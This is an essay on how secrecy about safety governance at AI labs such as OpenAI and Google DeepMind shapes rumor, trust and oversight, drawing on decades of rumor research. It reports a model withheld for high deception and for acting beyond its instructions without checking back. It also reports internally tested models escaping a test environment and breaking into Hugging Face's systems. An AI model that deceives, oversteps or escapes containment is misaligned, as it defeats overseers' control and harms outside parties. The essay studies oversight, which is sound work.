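# Secrecy about safety governance at AI labs: its effects on rumor, trust and oversight

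## Who decides on safety at an AI lab, and which parts of that can be secret?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs mostly judge for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train, use internally or offer to customers. Safety governance means the people, bodies and rules that determine whether a lab may train, use or release a model, and who can overrule that decision. Labs describe part of it in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks the lab tests for, what it will do at set thresholds and who decides. They keep other parts internal, so outsiders have to rely on inference, leaks and rumor. Rumors are unverified claims that circulate because people want to explain something uncertain that matters to them.

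On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The public learned the outcome and the general reason for it. OpenAI's own documents partly explain who inside the company had the authority to make the decision.

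### The route of a release decision at OpenAI

The main document is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. It covers three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research by AI. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of September 1, 2026, the first model to reach Critical was an earlier one in the Astra line, for its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

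The framework has no separate threshold for deception. Staff consider it when they assess the safeguards, because one argument that a powerful model is safe is that it has shown very few signs of deceiving or scheming. Test results like those of GPT-6.1 would weaken that argument.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, is the first to review a model before release. It reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower terms of release. The group has little independence. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

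The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts the risk that remains after the safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which relies on the same framework, still described the arrangement this way in November 2026.

The Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive. The framework gives it "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and demand reports, while "the Board" may reverse a decision or order a different course. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee more power. It sets out the conditions on which the attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company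 with a stated public mission, and OpenAI's is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. The committee could therefore have stopped GPT-6.1 after the advisory group had recommended it and Altman had approved it, without having to show that the model had crossed any threshold.

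Several other terms protect this power. The corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

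| Role at OpenAI | Part in a release decision | Names public? | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No names in the framework | Chief executive or delegate |
| Chief executive or delegate | Decides | Altman, yes; no delegate named in the framework | Safety and Security Committee; the board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Chair named in the memorandum; OpenAI announced members in 2024 | Nobody named in the memorandum; the nonprofit's board granted its powers |

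The memorandum provides for a power to halt launches, which has an effect only if the committee uses it, and an approval right, which blocks an action until the committee agrees. It calls for a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, points out that OpenAI has disclosed neither the contract's wording nor how it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders cannot tell which launches, if any, need the committee's consent.

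There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for data before "final review" had delayed models on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. The phrase "final review" suggests a routine check, which is closer to a right of approval than to an emergency power. But this is the chair's own account, and it did not include the names of the models or the reasons for the delays.

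The framework does not fully match the memorandum because it predates the restructuring and refers to a single board, where there are now two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, gives no newer account of release decisions and refers to the appendix of the 2025 document. It does add that, for EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the most serious risks. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For now, the memorandum is the better guide to the committee's powers because it is more recent, OpenAI signed it with a law officer, and a court in San Francisco can hear disputes about it.

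The committee's independence depends partly on how much the foundation's and corporation's boards overlap. Most directors of the foundation are also directors of the corporation, so they supervise their own work. Kolter was the sole exception until September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and for the US government, joined the foundation's board. Christiano attends the corporation's board as a non-voting observer, Stokel-Walker notes, and he also joined the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum had required one nonprofit-only director besides the chair within a year of the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a parallel condition that at least two directors, including the chair, not serve on the corporation's board. Christiano's appointment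 appears to satisfy both conditions, about a month before the deadline.

### Seven facts a lab can withhold

A governance fact is a checkable statement about safety governance, such as who sits on a committee or what vote is needed to remove its powers. Labs can withhold seven kinds of governance fact. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI because it has published enough for readers to see what is missing.

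1. That a body exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, set out the dispute, which left readers with two incompatible accounts of a basic fact.
2. Its members. When OpenAI (2024) created the Safety and Security Committee, it listed the directors and technical experts on it, Altman among them. The Preparedness Framework has no such list for the Safety Advisory Group.
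3. Its mandate. The committee's authority rests on a written resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. The memorandum quotes one clause of it, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the rest.
4. Who appoints and removes its members. OpenAI has published who appoints the Safety Advisory Group. The framework is silent on whether the chief executive can dismiss a member before the year is up, which would matter to anyone about to deliver an unwelcome recommendation.
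5. Who can override it. In Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, Stokel-Walker found no clear answer to who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, although a trust without a financial stake in the company can appoint most of its directors.
6. What it decided. The two formal delays at OpenAI became widely known through Kolter's testimony in court, and it is still unclear when they took place.
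7. Its reasons. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it told the public that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and left people to guess at what he had concealed.

A lab can publish a safety decision and its reasons without revealing how it reached the decision. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 and the main reasons for it became public on the same day, but they do not show whether Altman followed his own staff's advice or the committee had to step in. In the first case the ordinary process would have worked, while in the second it would have failed and only the last check would have caught the problem. Someone trying to predict what OpenAI will do with its next model would want to know which happened.

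Whether a governance fact is secret also depends on the audience, so calling it secret is of little use without specifying from whom. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send the approval-right contract to the attorney general, although the public cannot see it. Under the framework, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

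The question of who decides on safety also arises during internal testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. No release was pending when people made these safety decisions. The memorandum quotes the committee's remit as covering "model development and deployment". It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

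### How this differs from technical secrecy

Labs keep other secrets for reasons that have little to do with who decides on safety. They guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. They also guard their training methods from competitors and the details of their security from intruders. OpenAI, for example, lists its protections for unreleased weights in general terms (encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logging, screening of staff) but leaves out the particulars that would help an attacker. Knowing a committee member's name, or the majority needed to change a committee's powers, would not help a thief in any comparable way.

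The reasons for a decision can involve both kinds of secrecy. A full explanation of why a model failed a cybersecurity review might contain a working attack. A lab can usually state its reason without the dangerous details, as Jain did when she told the press that GPT-6.1 was too deceptive. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but reserves the right to redact or summarize it to protect safety or intellectual property. The promise applies to models that OpenAI deploys, and includes no matching commitment for models that it holds back.

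### Trust, trustworthiness and oversight

People's trust in a lab, meaning their willingness to rely on it, can differ from its trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves that reliance. A careful lab that explains nothing may get little trust, while a careless lab with good publicity may get a lot. A single good decision doesn't settle whether a lab deserves trust either. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thought that OpenAI had probably been right about GPT-6.1 and gave it some credit for apparently taking its duty to limit harm seriously. But he argued that nobody should depend on a private company to keep making such decisions well, because the incentives to release are strong, rivals may be less cautious, and outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for what it does next.

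Oversight is the power of someone outside a decision to learn of it, check it and change it, and different people hold different parts of that power. California's attorney general can learn a good deal, because OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter and he receives notice before the committee's authority changes. But the memorandum doesn't give him the power to stop a model on his own. Members of the public can learn what OpenAI chooses to publish or what a court case reveals, but they can't change anything directly.

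The Safety and Security Committee formally has all three parts. How well it can check a decision depends on how much time and help its members have, because they are part-time directors who review evidence from the company whose plans they may have to stop. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them do this.

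## How do rumors form when official information is missing?

When an AI lab doesn't explain a decision, people outside it and many inside it try to work out the reason themselves, and some of their guesses spread as rumors. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this process since the Second World War, mostly in schools, armies, workplaces and disaster areas. Their findings suggest which kinds of secrecy at AI labs are likely to produce rumors, how accurate those rumors are likely to be, and whether a denial would stop them.

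A rumor can be true. A report that a committee has blocked a model is a rumor until someone can confirm it, even if the committee did block it.

### Importance times ambiguity

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists, took up the subject because they worried about what rumors were doing to wartime morale. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) they proposed a "basic law of rumor":

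R ≈ i × a

Allport and Postman expressed rumor as R = i × a, where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. They multiplied the two factors because they thought that rumor needs both. As *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* (2020) explains, a product predicts no rumor when either factor is zero.

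Suppose, for illustration, that importance and ambiguity each run from 0 to 10. A subject with an importance of 8 and an ambiguity of 5 scores 40 when the two are multiplied. If someone then publishes conclusive evidence, ambiguity and the score both drop to zero, however much people still care. Adding the factors would leave a score of 8, implying that people keep spreading rumors about a settled matter. Multiplying them also implies that information reduces rumor most on important subjects. Removing one point of ambiguity lowers the score by 8 for this subject, but by only 2 for a subject with an importance of 2.

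In 1953 the psychologist A. Chorus added the listener's critical sense, c, to the formula as a divisor: R ≈ i × a ÷ c. By this formula, an audience twice as critical would produce half as much rumor. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk*, a history of rumor research, doubts that a lack of critical capacity explains much. When she studied crime rumors in internet newsgroups, she found that debunkers inadvertently helped believers refine and relaunch their stories in a form that was harder to attack.

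The law became standard in the field without much testing. Rosnow and Foster (2008) point out in *The Unravelling of Rumour and Gossip* that Allport and Postman adapted it from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on what influences people's predictions, not from research on rumor. Later researchers also had trouble measuring importance. Multiplication requires scales with a true zero, which a survey rating from 1 to 7 lacks. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani accepted that the formula names the right variables, but wrote in his encyclopedia article *Rumor* that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between them.

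Allport and Postman's own experiments tested how an account changes as people pass it on. One person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on down a chain. The accounts became shorter, kept only a few details and moved closer to what the participants expected. Because the experimenters told everyone to pass the description on, the results don't show how readily people spread rumors of their own accord.

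There is better evidence that importance affects who hears a rumor. In a housing project in the 1940s, a rumor spread that a community worker who wanted to set up a nursery school was a communist. Leon Festinger and his associates found that 62 percent of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, against 28 percent of the others. Parents of small children probably also talked to one another more, which may explain part of the gap. It is safest to take the law to mean that importance and ambiguity both matter, and to treat the idea that they multiply as an untested guess.

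### The missing examinations

The best-known field experiment on the subject took place in a girls' preparatory school. *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (Schachter and Burdick, 1955) studied what people do with a rumor when something puzzling happens around them. According to *Rumors during organizational change* (Bordia and DiFonzo, 2013), the experimenters first planted a rumor by implying to several pupils that someone had stolen some examinations. Later they had someone interrupt a class and take a girl away, saying only "Miss K. . . . please come with me". Shibutani reports that the principal removed four girls this way. Pupils who saw no such event served as the comparison.

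The pupils who had seen a classmate leave passed on the planted rumor at nearly twice the rate of those who had not, and they came up with far more new rumors. Schachter and Burdick were surprised to find no sign that the planted rumor changed as it spread, because the picture experiments had led researchers to expect distortion.

It is less clear whether uncertainty or importance caused the increase. Bordia and DiFonzo treat the removals as a change in uncertainty. Schachter and Burdick's own summary describes uncertainty as widespread and compares an important issue with a relatively unimportant one. Both readings make sense, because the sudden loss of a classmate gave the girls both a puzzle and a reason to care about it. The experiment therefore can't show whether importance and ambiguity multiply. That would take at least four groups, one for each combination of high and low importance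 and ambiguity. The experiment also took place in a single school, where friendships and class habits could have affected how much the girls talked.

Even so, this is the closest experimental parallel to a sudden, unexplained act by an institution, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Some pupils in both groups had already heard the story about the examinations, but it spread much further where they had just watched someone in authority do something strange and decline to explain it.

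### Rumor as improvised news

In *Improvised News* (1966), which drew on his study of Japanese Americans in internment camps in California, Shibutani instead treated rumor as a normal form of group problem-solving. People who lack reliable news pool what they know, propose interpretations, drop details that don't fit and settle on the account that seems most plausible. On this theory, rumor grows when the demand for news exceeds the supply from official channels. Shibutani argued that censorship widens this gap because it cuts the supply and, once people know about it, raises demand for unofficial news.

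His account differs from Allport and Postman's over whether rumors become less accurate as they travel. Errors pile up when people merely repeat a message, but people who are trying to find something out may correct them. Theodore Caplow studied informal communication among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the war and found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers checked what they heard, dropped details that officials denied and stopped listening to men who had proved unreliable. Numbers, however, often became distorted.

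Shibutani concluded that when excitement is mild, people assess reports critically and tend to arrive at something reasonably accurate. When it is intense, they accept whatever matches the prevailing mood. A week after severe floods in 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled after hearing a rumor that a dam was about to break. Groups can also reason badly without panic. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War came to believe, wrongly, that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder them. The soldiers had expected no resistance, and they interpreted the Belgian army's tactics through what they knew of French irregular fighters in 1870, which produced a coherent story that fitted their experience.

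Trust also matters more in Shibutani's theory. An official statement adds to the supply of news only if people believe it, so an institution that nobody trusts could publish a great deal and still not meet the demand. Allport and Postman's formula has no separate term for trust, although one could stretch "ambiguity" to include doubts about the source.

Both theories assume that rumors follow a gap in the evidence. Donovan argues that people often create the ambiguity themselves. She cites Terry Ann Knopf's work on race riots in the United States from 1967 to 1969, which found that an event looked ambiguous largely because the groups involved were already in conflict. Ralph Rosnow and Gary Alan Fine wrote in 1976 that contradictory reports can also add to the confusion where the press is free and divided. If so, publishing the facts will not end every rumor. Someone who already thinks a lab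 is reckless may find a published committee charter suspicious, while someone who admires the lab may never have wondered about its committees.

### Anxiety and belief

Rosnow later revised the basic law because it left out emotion. In his version, people spread rumors to cope with anxiety as well as uncertainty, and they prefer rumors they find credible. Rosnow and Foster add that when anxiety is intense, people check less carefully whether a rumor makes sense.

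Some of the evidence that anxiety helps rumors spread comes from very small experiments. Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, asked 24 college students to retake an exam orally. While they waited, half watched a classmate fail and the other half went over easy sample questions. The anxious students repeated rumors more eagerly. Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing*, combined 31 studies of online misinformation and found that anxiety was the strongest of five influences on sharing. Its correlation with sharing was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation.

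*A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, by Pezzo and Beckstead, reports two studies of rumors about real events, a student's sudden death from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. The studies focused on differences between rumors the same person had heard, so that people who are generally anxious or talkative would not skew the results. Belief in a rumor strongly affected whether people passed it on. The anxiety a rumor caused typically had no overall effect, and its influence depended on how strongly people believed the rumor.

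Belief is therefore the better-supported addition to the law. Belief also helps explain why rumors about an institution tend to resemble what people already think of it, since those are the rumors they find credible.

### Rumors at work

The rumor researchers Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia followed a division of a manufacturing company while it cut its workforce by half. They surveyed employees four times, asking how uncertain and anxious they felt, how many rumors they had heard in the past month and how many they had passed on. They report that in every survey, the more anxious and uncertain employees had passed on a larger share of the rumors they had heard.

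Employees' uncertainty and anxiety peaked just before management announced the layoffs. Both had fallen by the next survey, even though the news was bad and the layoffs had not yet happened. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but the timing fits the idea that not knowing was a large part of the strain. Talking did not relieve the strain, as employees who heard more rumors at the first survey were more uncertain and anxious at the second.

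Employees who trusted management spread rumors when they felt anxious or uncertain, but those who distrusted it spread them regardless of how they felt. The distrustful employees' written comments suggested that many wanted revenge for what they saw as broken promises. Repeatedly hearing negative rumors also predicted greater distrust later, even after DiFonzo and Bordia controlled for earlier distrust. If an institution lets rumors spread for months, its audience may therefore become too distrustful for further information to calm.

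Rumors in organizations are mostly about a few subjects. During a restructuring at a large public hospital in Australia, Bordia and his colleagues sent surveys to all 3,200 employees, and 776 of them described the last rumor they had heard about the changes. Nearly half of the rumors were about how the changes would affect people's jobs. The next largest group was about the supposed real plan, such as making the hospital private. The third largest group was allegations of incompetence, waste and cynical motives among the managers. Publishing only a new organization chart would have addressed some of the second group and little of the rest.

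### When rumors turn out to be accurate

*The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, an article from DiFonzo's university, RIT, puts the accuracy of most workplace rumors at 95 percent. It summarizes surveys and interviews with employees and public relations professionals. The figure is probably too high, because it relies on people's recollections, and a rumor that came true is easier to remember than one that faded away. Many workplace rumors also concern things that someone at the workplace already knows, such as who is about to leave.

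*Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2002) reports another survey, in which heads of communications at Fortune 500 companies and chief executives of public relations firms answered questions about rumors they had dealt with. Rumors that people discussed more actively tended to be more accurate. Shibutani's theory would predict this, because more discussion gives people more chances to check a claim against what others know.

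For a rumor to be accurate, the people discussing it need access to the facts and must want the truth. Bordia and DiFonzo stress that people often want something else, such as their friends' approval or revenge. Employees who feel that their employer has broken its promises are much more likely to spread a damaging rumor about management. An angry former employee may therefore know more than anyone outside the company but still be an unreliable source on its leaders' motives.

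Rumors online reach many people who have no way to check them. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) notes that resharing a post forwards its original wording, so the gradual distortion seen in the picture experiments can't occur. But resharing also passes on any error in the original. In an interview for Caplan's *How to Combat Gossip*, DiFonzo said that online groups make sense of rumors much as people do face to face. He thought a rumor had a fair chance of becoming accurate if people with diverse opinions discussed it actively, and a poorer chance if it circulated only among the like-minded.

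Online readers may also mistake factual detail for evidence. The Institute for Public Relations' *Effects of Online Rumors on Attribution of Crisis Responsibility* describes an experiment in which 366 people read about a food-poisoning case whose cause was still unknown. Rumors that made factual claims were more convincing than those that expressed opinions, and led people to blame the organization more. A post that names a committee and gives a vote count would probably seem more credible than a complaint about a lab's culture, even if the vote never took place.

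Rumor can still be useful to outsiders. American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* argues that it can be especially valuable when official sources have an incentive to hide information, as when an energy company withholds pollution data. Labs have similar incentives, so outsiders who ignored every unverified claim about them would miss some true ones.

### Denials and "no comment"

An institution facing a rumor can confirm it, deny it, explain the situation or refuse to discuss it. DiFonzo and Bordia asked senior public relations officers what had worked. Holmes (2002) reports that the officers heard worrying rumors almost weekly. They reported success with stating the organization's values, making clear that it had formal procedures for the issue, and explaining how it would reach its decision. They agreed that refusing to comment, spreading counter-rumors and hunting for the culprits did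 not work.

Two of the successful responses amount to publishing facts about governance. A company that explains how it will decide on a merger tells people what can happen and when, without revealing the outcome. DiFonzo and Bordia describe this as putting bounds on uncertainty. An AI lab could do the same by saying who will review a delayed model and who will make the final decision, even if the test results have to stay confidential. The evidence is limited because the officers were judging their own work, and some also remembered rumors that died out after being ignored.

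Experiments support the officers' low opinion of "no comment". In work that DiFonzo described to Caplan, he and Bordia found that people who read a refusal to comment became more uncertain and more inclined to suspect a cover-up. But DiFonzo said a company may avoid raising suspicion if it adopted a no-comment policy before the rumor began, follows it strictly and gives it as the reason for its silence. Some companies that often face rumors about their shares do this. People then can't infer anything from the silence, because the company would have responded the same way whether the rumor was true or false. DiFonzo based this advice on business practice and did not cite an experiment testing it.

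*Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, by Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz, compared how well different sources could deny a rumor that an organization was about to close. Denials reduced belief in the rumor and anxiety more when people saw the source as honest. The source's rank and knowledge had no overall effect on either. A chief executive is usually the best-informed person who could deny a rumor about a company's decisions, but that won't help much if the audience doubts his honesty.

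A speaker's interests also affect how well a correction works. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false rumor that the 2010 US health care law would create "death panels". In one experiment, 1,701 people read nothing, the rumor alone, or the rumor with a correction. EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, a summary of his work, warns that corrections often backfire by reinforcing the rumor. Rebuttals may work best when they come from politicians speaking against their own interests. By that logic, a critic of a lab who confirms that its safety committee reviewed a model should persuade more people than the lab's press office, because people expect the press office to say so.

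Shibutani was more pessimistic and thought denials usually fail, because a rumor develops only if people find it plausible. The disagreement may come from the settings. Participants in a laboratory study have often just learned of both the rumor and the organization, so they have little reason to hold on to the story. For instance, *Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, by Bordia, DiFonzo and colleagues, used a rumor about an e-mail virus. In public life, a rumor often confirms something people have believed for years, so it is much harder to dispel with a single statement.

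### What this predicts for AI labs

A conspicuous act that a lab does not explain should produce much more rumor than an omission that nobody notices. When a lab suddenly removes an executive, everyone knows that something has happened and that they don't know why, as when the girls were removed from their classrooms. When a lab doesn't publish a list of committee members, people don't wonder about it until somebody points out that the list is missing. Rumor should also subside once the lab gives a credible explanation, even an unwelcome one. The first prediction would be weakened if a long-unnoticed omission set off as much speculation as a public dismissal. However, a dismissal is usually more important as well as more visible, so visibility may not explain all of the difference. A lack of rumor also wouldn't show that an omission is harmless, since a hidden clause that lets a company remove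 its overseers could affect safety for years without anyone discussing it.

Rumors are probably more accurate when insiders take part. Employees can compare a claim with what they have seen, and they have reason to want the truth when their jobs or work depend on it. Outsiders talking among themselves have fewer facts to check a story against, so their versions probably reflect their existing opinions of the lab. The gap in accuracy is probably largest for concrete events, such as whether somebody is leaving, and smallest for motives, which even colleagues have to guess. Confidentiality agreements probably narrow this gap by keeping informed people out of the conversation, and bitter disputes probably narrow it by giving insiders reasons to mislead. The prediction fails if insiders' claims prove no more accurate than strangers' once the facts come out.

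A denial is unlikely to do much to stop a rumor if the audience distrusts its source, however senior or well informed that source is. It is likely to work better from someone with a reputation for honesty and nothing to gain, particularly if others can check the evidence for it. If a lab's harshest critics dropped a rumor as readily after a press office statement as after an independent investigation, the experimental findings on honesty would not apply to AI labs.

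## What did people believe when Google and OpenAI withheld names or reasons?

After Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the two companies refused for years to say who sat on an ethics board they had agreed to create. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, it explained the decision in one sentence. Evidence from a lawsuit has since made it possible to check many of the explanations people proposed for Altman's dismissal. Much less is known about the ethics board, so only a few guesses about it can be checked.

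### DeepMind's unnamed board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. Shead (2016) reported that DeepMind's cofounders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale because they wanted Google to consider the ethics of the technology it was buying. Neither company confirmed the board when they announced the deal, and the public heard about it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as a sign that the company was leading on AI ethics. But they would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever formally met.

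People began guessing within days. In early February 2014, the academics Lin and Selinger (2014) pointed out in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that Google had bought seven robotics companies in a single month, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. They asked whether Google was building a robot army, or something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. They also suggested that Google might just want a better search engine, and that the wilder talk might be gossip filling an "information-vacuum". They were most unsettled that DeepMind had insisted on a board at all, which could have been a routine precaution or a sign that the founders were afraid of what they were building.

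Other people drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A machine learning researcher told the technology site Re/code that the board looked like "self-aggrandizement", because AI was nowhere near advanced enough to need one. Neither side could show that the other was wrong without a list of the board's members or a statement of its powers.

By 2016 people were asking whether DeepMind's ethics board did anything. Shead called it one of the biggest mysteries in tech, and a podcast from IEET, a technology ethics institute, *Google's DeepMind Ethics Board* (2016), asked whether it was a myth. That December, Nature World News (2016) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind cofounder, was still withholding the members' names, although he had said he wanted to release them.

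DeepMind confirmed that the board existed, so the leak was accurate. The robot army theory now looks unlikely. Google's parent company agreed to sell Boston Dynamics in 2017, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had bought the company for a secret military project. The theory that the board was a myth or a vanity project also looks weak. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported, from unnamed sources, that a legal agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It also reported that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board.

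If that report is right, people speculating about the board missed the two facts that mattered most for oversight. The board had a legal claim on DeepMind's most important future technology, and some of its members did the work it was supposed to govern. Publishing the board's charter and its members' names in 2014 would have revealed both facts.

### Google's named council

Google was much more open about its next attempt. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, which it published in March 2019, introduced eight outside advisers and linked to their biographies. They included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April.

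Google cancelled its external AI ethics council nine days after announcing it, before the council had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. James was president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Another member had already withdrawn.

Google published the names of the council's members, which gave critics accurate information to work from. Employees objected to a member whose record was public, and Google had to decide whether to defend her appointment. Google withheld the names of DeepMind's board members, so nobody could object to them in this way, and people speculated about robots instead.

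The public board was much worse for Google in the short run. It collapsed in just over a week, while the secret board embarrassed the company mildly for years. An executive who compared the two might decide to keep the next list of names private, and fear of campaigns against named members is one argument for anonymous reviewers. However, DeepMind never showed that the secret board did anything, so its survival is not evidence that it was useful.

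The comparison can't isolate the effect of openness, because the two boards differed in other ways. DeepMind's board was created under a contract between two companies, while the 2019 council could only give advice. Google's employees were also much better organized by 2019, and their protests the year before had led the company to let a military AI contract lapse. The choice of members mattered too, since the council might have survived with a less divisive eighth member, and publishing the names of DeepMind's board members might have caused no protest in 2014.

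### "Not consistently candid"

When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it disclosed who was involved but kept its detailed reasons secret. The November 17 announcement (OpenAI, 2023) named the four remaining directors: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, would step down as chairman of the board. The directors said a review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their work, but they gave no examples.

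TechCrunch published eight "totally speculative" theories the same day, some its own and some from around the web, and told readers to "expect to hear a lot of rumors before we hear the real thing". Altman might have arranged a major deal without the directors' knowledge, or disagreed with them over strategy. He might have concealed losses, an expensive secret project or investments of his own. OpenAI might have had a serious security or privacy breach. Other theories involved a clash over AI ethics, legal liability for training on pirated books, a coup by Murati and an unspecified personal matter. TechCrunch doubted several of these. For instance, it noted that the board would hardly have promoted Murati if the cause were a security failure, since she was responsible for safety and products.

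The most popular explanation for Sam Altman's ouster soon became a split at OpenAI between expanding the business and developing AGI safely. The day after the ouster, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) reported in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* that some employees saw his drive to build the leading AI business as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission. Within days, *What's Sam's fault, man?* (2023), a website set up to explain the ouster, attributed it to this split.

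Bloomberg reported that Altman had been trying to raise billions of dollars for a new chip company, and that his side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship with the board. BGR also mentioned a planned AI device involving the former Apple designer Jony Ive, but pointed out that both projects would have benefited OpenAI, which made them less convincing as grounds for dismissing him.

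Five days after the dismissal, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported a possible explanation. It cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery, called Q*, could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems. Commentators guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions give the best results, with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. In The Jerusalem Post's version of the story, the sources described the letter as one of many grievances, and Reuters had been unable to see a copy.

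These qualifications soon disappeared. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fired Sam Altman To Stop Him From Releasing Human-Threatening AI Model* presented one reported factor among several as the whole reason, much as accounts in Allport and Postman's picture experiments lost details as people passed them on. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had ridiculed AI "doomers", asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk, who had cofounded OpenAI and later left it, replied that something must have scared Sutskever enough to want Altman gone.

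### What later evidence supports

The first official answer came from WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the previous board, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners as causes. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

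OpenAI did not release the full report on Sam Altman's firing (OODA Loop, 2024). Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters the firing was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". Fortune (2024) pointed out that the summary did not say what had caused the breakdown. The review contradicted several rumors but did not offer a concrete explanation in their place.

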